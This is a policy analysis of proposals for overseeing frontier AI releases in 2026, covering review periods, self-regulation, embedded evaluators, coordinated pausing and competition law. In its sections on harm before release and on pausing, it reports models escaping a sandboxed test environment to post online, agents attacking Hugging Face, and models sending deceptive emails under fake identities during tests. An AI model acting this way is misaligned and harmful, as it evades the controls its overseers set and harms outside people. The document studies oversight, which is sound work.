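| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | A list of staff and a signed contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls on models | A published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls | An internal document |
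| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | A meeting |

All four dates were still ahead in early December 2026, so nobody could yet say who would meet them. None is a deadline for an auditor's findings, so a company could meet all four before an auditor had examined a single model. A deadline for hiring an auditor is still worth having, because hiring one is a necessary first step towards checked evidence. The roadmap is a promise to announce further dates, which will matter more if they come with a deadline for each control to be working and a named party to confirm it. The plans that American banks wrote after their 2009 stress test had a completion date and the Treasury's money behind them.

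The first deadline may change very little for some signatories. OpenAI already had agreements with outside evaluators when the White House announced the dates, and the Accord allows an evaluator to serve as the auditor. The deadline could have more effect on a company with no such arrangement. However, every company that still needs an auditor will be looking for one in the same four weeks. Suitable auditors are scarce, so companies are more likely to choose one that can start at once, which may not be the most thorough.

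Each company also chooses its own auditor, and an auditor that asks for more access or time may lose the contract to one that asks for less. State law may limit this problem. The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* reports that, in the same month as the Accord, California enacted the first state rules on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

The Accord has no stated consequences for companies that don't comply, according to the same article. A missed date might still hurt a company more than it did after Seoul, because all six companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the American government, and a public rebuke from the president would get more attention than a gap in METR's list. Someone would first have to notice the failure, though. A missing roadmap would be obvious on 1 January, but a weak internal standard would be visible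 only to the company, its auditor and the board committee that is supposed to review it.

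## Review periods before an AI model is released

The White House dates fall on the same day for every signatory, whatever stage its models have reached. The main alternative is a review period, which runs separately for each model. Developers that finish early keep their lead, so they have less reason to refuse, and examiners get a steadier workload. If five developers each release a flagship model every 75 days and each model needs a 30-day examination, examiners are examining two models at a time on average. With a common date, they would have five at once for 30 days and then none for 45.

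In the model of release races, a wait that applies equally to everyone does not remove the reward for being first. The case for a review period therefore depends on what problems examiners can find in that time and what happens if they find one.

### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme for examining powerful models. The agencies had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, consults other officials and then decides which models cross that threshold, known in the order as "covered frontier models".

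Under the Trump AI order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. That release is limited, and the public launch may come later. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that 30 days is a maximum, and that a developer doesn't have to hold a model back if the examiners haven't finished.

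The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so if a developer granted the full period, it would just meet the minimum that independent evaluations often need under the AEF-1 standard.

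The order covers only hacking, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in other ways. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests for biological and chemical risks as well. By May 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

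### What held up Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened against two developers that summer, before the new scheme was ready. In June it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, puts the shutdown at 19 days. The order came after the models' release, so customers who relied on them lost access without warning.

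Hoping to avoid the same outcome, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public about two weeks later, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

These episodes make it doubtful that the reviews are "voluntary". De Mooy thinks the developers probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The government can obtain access without a licensing law because it can switch off a model with an export-control order. That makes a federal review much harder to refuse than the Olympiad organisers' request for silence. The same power could make the review unpredictable or political. Tom's Hardware cited a Cato Institute analyst who feared that officials could use their influence over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's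 decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

The executive order contains no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers that doing so could hurt their chances of winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

### A rulebook that only participants have seen

A White House official said the agencies had finished the AI framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it.

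Some of the US government's private rules for reviewing AI models have become public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the scheme reportedly covers only closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. Officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, each model sits in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it.

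Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by September. The scheme was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* as a licensing system in practice. Outsiders can't tell which models, if any, the government has examined under the finished scheme unless a developer or official discloses this.

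Even if an NSA examination is very good, customers and rivals can't use it to judge a safety claim unless someone publishes the tests or the results. A developer could still advertise that its model had completed the federal review, and De Mooy expects the government to present this to companies as a reason to take part.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. The paper proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation admits this would take extra time and resources, and a 30-day limit leaves little time for it.

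A review period of "up to" 30 days also brings back the pressure to rush, because each developer can shorten it. Suppose developer A finishes a model on 1 March and grants the full 30 days, so it releases on 31 March. Developer B finishes on 20 March and grants only five days, so it releases on 25 March, overtaking A by accepting less scrutiny. A fixed period for everyone would prevent this.

De Mooy also found it unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when they run out. She proposes a firm limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. Like Project Zero's deadline, this would push the slower party to finish, but here that party is the examiner, and the developer controls how soon the examiner can start. A developer could use up the time by providing a faulty connection or withholding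 documents, so the review period should start only once the examiners have the access they need.

Leaving out open-weight models, which anyone can download, is harder to defend. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, but no developer can recall an open model once people have copied it. A check before release matters more for such a model because it may be the last chance to act. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry US officials most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although their developers had little reason to volunteer.

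### A self-regulator for AI developers

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

AI developers would fund the new body, but independent members would hold a majority on its board. It would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes Hassabis as writing that developers would at first submit models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives this period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass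 them before deployment in the United States. The plan covers open and closed models from any country, though Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government control. It has practical advantages because developers can afford far more testing than a federal centre with $10 million a year, and a standing procedure would spare them another overnight shutdown.

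Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies.

Critics doubt that a body can be strict with the companies that pay for it, and FINRA's record partly supports them. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because its clients are involved in securities disputes. But FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has also criticized the system, saying that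 some large firms find occasional fines cheaper than compliance.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the plan with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not fund whoever defines "safe". They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or access.

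These safeguards would protect the examiners' judgement, but they wouldn't give the examiners power to stop a release. FINRA can expel a brokerage, and American law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to be members. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could still release its model. In the first, voluntary stage, the body could stop a funder from releasing a model only if customers, insurers or the government cared about its verdict. In the second stage, it would need a law. Hassabis set no date for that stage and didn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but told Kahn's readers that the plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

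Reports conflict about what became of the plan. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a body under the SEC. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement in September that it was working on an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

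Much of the conflict probably comes from a change of plan. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) explains that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Stan adds that the Authority would reportedly set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined. Setting standards for other testers is a smaller job than Hassabis proposed. In early December 2026 the Authority still appeared to be a plan. The White House dates announced that month, which iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* also covered, apply to each company separately.

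### What the law requires at release

Existing laws on frontier models focus more on documents than on time for examination. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report is public, but a developer can comply by publishing it on launch day, which gives outsiders no chance to challenge it before release.

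Under the European Union's code of practice, a signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market. Officials see much more than the public, which may get only a summary. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators amended it to bring it close to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 will matter well beyond the state, and New York's amendments fit that argument.

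All three sets of rules make it harder to release a model with only a promise to document it later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them requires a developer to wait while an outsider examines the model. A legislature could create a review period by requiring the same report 30 days before release and giving an examiner access to the model on the day the report arrives.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers, whether or not they release a model, to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The default schedule is every three months.

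### Harm before release

Developers use new models internally long before they sell them, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened at that stage. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post a result on GitHub, though its test environment blocked internet access. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the environment, then posted the result. OpenAI paused its use of the model and built new safeguards. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another.

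A 30-day review of a launch-ready model can come too late to catch such problems. The reported limit on employees' access would reduce internal use during the 30-day federal review, but a developer could already have been using the model for months.

Testing a model can itself cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests in July 2026. Its staff had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, which included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they weren't separate incidents, and is now building tighter network controls. A longer review period would mean more testing of this kind, and examiners without secure facilities could cause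 more harm.

Some governments and campaigners want developers' duties to begin earlier. In November, Australia announced that it would require security controls at every stage of development as well as independent evaluation, with significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies covered. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models.

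In joint comments on a draft of the federal scheme, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly asked the White House to let them keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference during development. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) attributes this account to Politico. The request is reasonable for minor changes, since a 30-day wait for each would stop ordinary work. But minor changes can add up to a very different model, so a rule would have to define when a new review is due.

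### Evaluators who stay inside the company

With continuous access, there is no need to choose a single moment to check a model. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 let outside evaluators use some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each evaluator will do.

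| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training runs |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results |
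| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training |

METR and Goodfire can find a problem while OpenAI still has time to change the training. In a release review, however, the examiner sees a finished model, and the developer may have to choose between an expensive delay and a quick repair.

Continuous access also suits the current pace of releases. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that by November, Anthropic had replaced September's Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. If new versions arrive every two or three months, a 30-day review takes up a third to a half of the time between releases. Evaluators who already know the company's systems could spend those days testing instead of setting up.

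Evaluators would still need the days set aside for review before release. A model's behaviour can change until training ends, and evaluators may not see the safeguards until late, as happened to SecureBio with GPT-5.6.

Evaluators inside a company also depend on it heavily. OpenAI chose these four evaluators and defined their tasks, and it says that its own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish findings. OpenAI signed the agreements under pressure, including from its commitments in the White House Accord, and could let them lapse when the pressure eases. It describes access and reporting under the agreements, but no power to halt a training run or postpone a release. If METR finds a serious danger during a training run, OpenAI will decide whether to stop, knowing that its competitors may continue.

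## Proposals for a shared calendar of AI training, testing and release

A developer would find it easier to stop a training run if its competitors had to stop too. Review periods don't require competitors to stop training, because they start when a model is nearly finished. Some proposals would put training on a shared timetable, or require all companies to halt work if one of them gets a dangerous test result. None is in force, though in November 2026 Anthropic began following parts of its own proposal alone.

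### One schedule for the whole industry

The most detailed proposal would put every frontier developer on the same yearly cycle, run by a regulator. Developers would first register their plans, stating how they expect the new model to behave and what would make them halt its training.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The regulator raises the limit on the size of training runs, and registered runs begin |
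| 30 June | Last day for submitting a model that will count as simultaneous with the others |
| July to December | The regulator tests the models, partly with secret questions, and rivals may try to show faults in them |
| 31 December | Models that pass go on sale |

The regulator handles later submissions in the order they arrive. If no model of the new size passes, the next increase is postponed until one does. Safety researchers spend the following year studying the approved models. Models two or three generations old need no approval.

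The plan's author argues that developers then gain nothing by rushing, because one that finishes training in one month releases on the same day as one that takes six. This is true of release dates. A one-year gap between dates also falls within the 5 to 19 months required in the release model, and the size limit stops a developer from releasing a larger model a year early.

The pressure to submit by 30 June depends on how the regulator treats late submissions, which the plan does not specify. Suppose each examination takes six months. If the regulator starts on a late model at once, a developer that submits on 14 July can sell its model in mid-January, two weeks after the others. If the regulator finishes the June batch first, that developer must wait until the following summer, which gives developers a strong reason to submit unfinished models on time.

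The author lists several weaknesses. The limit on training size doesn't stop developers from improving a model after its main training or letting it compute for longer on each question. It also encourages developers to look for new algorithms, which might make progress more erratic. The scheme has no rule on dangerous behaviour during training, and it doesn't cover models that use far less computing power than the leaders' models. Approved models might each be safe alone but, in large numbers, make it easier for AI systems to seize control. If the current leaders are the most careful developers, the schedule does nothing to protect their lead.

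Improvement after the main training looks like the worst of these problems in 2026. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months, probably without training a new base model each time. A yearly limit on size would barely have slowed that.

One reader of the plan questioned whether all developers have to follow the same schedule. The author had argued that commercial developers will all start their runs as soon as the limit rises, so the runs will be simultaneous. The reader replied that this happens only because the limit rises in one jump. The regulator could instead raise it monthly (a threefold yearly increase is about 9.6% a month) and give each model a fixed period for training and testing. The fixed period removes the reward for rushing, because a developer that must wait a year from registration gains nothing by finishing in a month.

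The author had not considered this, and the reply seems correct. It does let developers gain a lead again, because one that registers a month earlier also releases a month earlier, with a limit about 9% lower. But racing to register is much less harmful than racing to skip tests.

### Six models and two evaluation teams

Separate dates also spread out the evaluators' work, as review periods do. Suppose six developers each have a model that takes four weeks to examine, and two evaluation teams can each examine one model at a time. The teams would need 12 weeks to examine all six models.

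| Arrangement | Wait for each model | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| All six arrive on one date and go on sale together | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| All six arrive on one date and go on sale as each examination ends | 4, 4, 8, 8, 12 and 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| One arrives every two weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

With a common date, somebody has to choose which two models go first, and the developers of the last two will object to waiting eight weeks longer than the first two. If the rules allow only four weeks for all the testing, the teams can give each model one and a third weeks, a third of the four weeks it needs. Four more teams would solve the problem, but if the six developers return every 12 weeks, all six teams would be idle two-thirds of the time. With staggered dates, two teams can test all six models and are always busy.

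This assumes that models arrive at even intervals. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra two days apart in September 2026, and a third developer arriving that week would have found both teams busy for nearly a month. Staggering therefore needs a booking system and a rule for developers that miss their slots.

The yearly plan avoids the bottleneck by allowing six months for testing. Two teams could provide 52 team-weeks in that time, more than double the 24 needed. But a model ready in March would stay off the market until the end of December, and at the present pace its developer would normally have replaced it several times by then.

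### A gap that grows with each release

A milder proposal lets developers choose their own dates but sets a minimum gap between each developer's frontier releases, not counting minor updates. The gap starts at two weeks and grows by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Developers spend the extra time on outside testing and publishing risk summaries. If one developer breaks the agreement, the others can shorten their gaps again.

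The proposal borrows the idea from nuclear arms control, where rivals accepted gradual limits more readily than an immediate stop. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its main limits.

It isn't clear whether the two weeks are the whole first gap or an addition to the developer's usual one. If they are the whole gap, the minimum rises from two weeks to four, six and eight, and a developer that releases every ten weeks wouldn't have to slow down until the sixth gap, almost a year after the agreement began. If they are an addition, the same developer's next gaps are 12, 14 and 16 weeks, so the agreement slows it from the start.

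A growing gap between releases gives a developer some reason to get each model right, because it can't replace a half-finished one for weeks. But once the gap ends, the developer can race a rival as before. It could also call a new model a minor update, so someone else would have to determine whether the model counts as a frontier release. And if no examination is required during the gap, the developer may just have more time to build.

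### Pausing together when a model fails

A fixed timetable runs whether or not anyone has found a danger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that developers stop only after a test has found one. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back its release and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
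3. Other developers receive a warning and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under the scheme, a developer that reports a danger and pauses is less likely to lose its lead, because its rivals pause too. How well this works depends on who runs the tests and who can enforce the pause, so Alaga and Schuett compare four versions.

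| Version | Who enforces the pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Developers can hide results or design tests that their models will pass |
| Contract among developers | The developers, through financial penalties | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all | The auditor, who also decides when work resumes | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
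| Legal requirement | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | Legislators may be less likely to act than developers are to sign a contract |

Alaga and Schuett favour the third version as the best balance between what would help society and what developers might accept. They would settle for voluntary pausing only until something stronger is possible. They also see legal obstacles, especially in competition law. Auditors can also cause harm, because some tests try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

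Much of the scheme depends on which scores count as failures and which models count as similar, but Alaga and Schuett leave these definitions to others. A narrow definition of "similar" would let a developer with a weaker model keep training and catch up. Alaga and Schuett note that when different auditors test different developers, a developer that is behind might even want to trigger a pause.

The incidents of 2026 would have tested the warning step. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google's happened in May, but the company disclosed them in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A scheme that relied on Google to warn its rivals would have given them nothing to act on for four months. An auditor inside the company might have done better.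 (These were failures of behaviour more than of capability, but Alaga and Schuett say the scheme could cover both.)

The developers' own pauses that year went no further than the second step. OpenAI suspended use of the model that had escaped its test environment, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. No agreement required Anthropic or Google to stop similar work while OpenAI investigated.

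### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that proposals to pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months.

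Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. That was a sensible place to start, since nobody can enforce a limit on pace without seeing what happens inside a company.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible law. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would limit how soon developers could use a new model to help build the next one.

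The fifth principle is the closest to a limit on pace. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considers two ways to set such a limit. The law could cap the computing power that developers use to make models more capable, or it could ban models above certain capability levels unless their safeguards have improved to match. He prefers the second. That option avoids the main fault of the yearly plan's size limit, because it covers improvements from later work as well as from larger training runs. But it sets no dates, so developers would probably race to be first to satisfy the regulator at each level.

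A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next, starting with whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

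OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the N pieces that actually occur the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A lower figure is better. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Suppose a model gives a ten-word sentence a total probability of one in 10 billion. The model's perplexity is 10 if the laboratory counts by words, but about 3.2 if it splits each word into two pieces. A shared limit would therefore require every laboratory to use the same texts and the same unit. Even then, how well a model predicts text is a poor guide to what it can do after further training or with good tools.

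UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan is therefore much more developed on enforcement, though it is still an outline.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. From the opposite side, David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. Established developers can afford audits more easily than small ones, but that doesn't show that the audits are unnecessary.

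### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, that more than 100 others were to follow, and that smaller research projects continued. The company says it will wait longer if the safeguards aren't good enough in January.

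*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The critical newsletter Tech Trenches replied in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough.

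Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. As Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing also came before the essay, which appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading, so the delay wasn't invented for the essay.

The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so it had a new product to sell while it waited. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described holding models back as costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model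 over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, yet by November it was delaying a training run alone. The two decisions are compatible because the promise could have forced Anthropic to stop for a long time when it was behind, whereas the company chose the length and timing of this delay. Since the delay was Anthropic's choice, rivals can't count on it to wait again.

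Amodei hopes that competitors will copy good practice to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". The adoption of embedded evaluators is some evidence for this, since Anthropic committed to them in September and OpenAI signed its own agreements in November, though the White House Accord was pushing in the same direction. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also leads others into a race towards superintelligence, and that its standards are still far too low. Giving evaluators access reduces a developer's lead relatively little, so rivals' willingness to copy it is weak evidence that they would copy a delay.

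### Developers who don't join

The yearly plan relies on the American market to get foreign developers to take part. Drug companies often abandon a drug that American regulators won't approve, even if they could sell it at home, and the author expects AI developers to behave similarly. The United States could also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that refuse. This pressure could work on a company that needs American customers or chips, but it is much weaker against a developer that gives its model away, because people can download the model from servers elsewhere.

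The plan's author also assumed that hardly anyone outside the United States was trying to advance frontier AI. Amodei now estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Under a yearly cycle, that gap is within a single generation, so these models would need approval like any other.

The growing-gap proposal suggests that Chinese developers might join, since a few extra weeks are small compared with how far behind they already are. But if they stay out, the American lead could disappear quickly. If American developers add 2 weeks to a ten-week cycle, then 4, then 6, and so on, they lose n(n + 1) weeks after n releases. A 26-week lead would be gone by the fifth release, after about a year and a half, and a 52-week lead by the seventh, after nearly two and a half years.

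That calculation assumes that each week of waiting delays progress by a week, and that Chinese developers advance independently. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, slowing the leaders slows them too. Members could also shorten their gaps again as an outsider approached. The agreement might then provide an extra year or two, which is roughly how much Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

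Open-weight models also make coordinated pausing harder, because developers can't restrict access to copies people have already downloaded. Alaga and Schuett therefore ask participants not to release the weights of frontier models. A developer whose business depends on open models would be unlikely to accept. If its models were already public, a warning about a similar model would tell people about a danger in models that nobody could withdraw.

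### Use inside the company before release

Under the yearly plan, a developer that finishes its model in February can't sell it until 31 December, but the timetable lets its own researchers use it during those ten months. If the model helps them design a better successor, finishing early is still a large advantage. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed much of this to help from AI. METR based its estimate partly on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff.

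Under Amodei's proposal, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and researchers could study the new model in the meantime. Where new versions arrive every two or three months, the wait would last about as long as the gap between versions, so developers could make little use of a new model to improve its immediate successor.

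Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of that time. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier. It bars research meant to make future models more capable but allows work on safety and security. The two kinds of work are often hard to tell apart. For example, a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning may make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as which.

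Outsiders can't see who uses a company's unreleased model or for what. Evaluators inside the company could check its usage records and ask researchers what they were working on. A regulator enforcing the same wait at several developers would need evaluators with that access at each one, and a common rule for classifying the research they find.

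## Whether competition law lets rivals agree on dates

Developers that agree among themselves to delay a release may break competition law, even though a regulator can order them to wait. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A release date can matter to customers almost as much as a price. Suppose developer A finishes a model on 1 March and B finishes one on 20 March, and they have agreed to release both on 1 April. Customers may wait a month longer for A's model, and B doesn't have to cut its prices in March to keep its customers.

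Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. Anthropic chose its six-week training delay alone, so the delay raises no section 1 problem. Rivals could copy the delay as long as they made no agreement to do so.

### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American courts use two main standards for agreements between competitors. Agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output are usually illegal "per se", meaning in themselves. A plaintiff only has to prove the agreement exists, and the companies can't defend it by showing it did some good.

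For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the effects on competition. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the companies can reply that it also brings benefits. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefits.

Courts sometimes weigh the effects of an agreement to limit output, rather than condemning it automatically, if the product couldn't exist without cooperation. College football teams must agree on rules and a schedule, or they would have no games to sell. In 1984 the Supreme Court therefore weighed the effects of a college sports association's limits on televised games, though it still struck them down. AI developers can sell their models without a shared schedule, so this argument would help them less.

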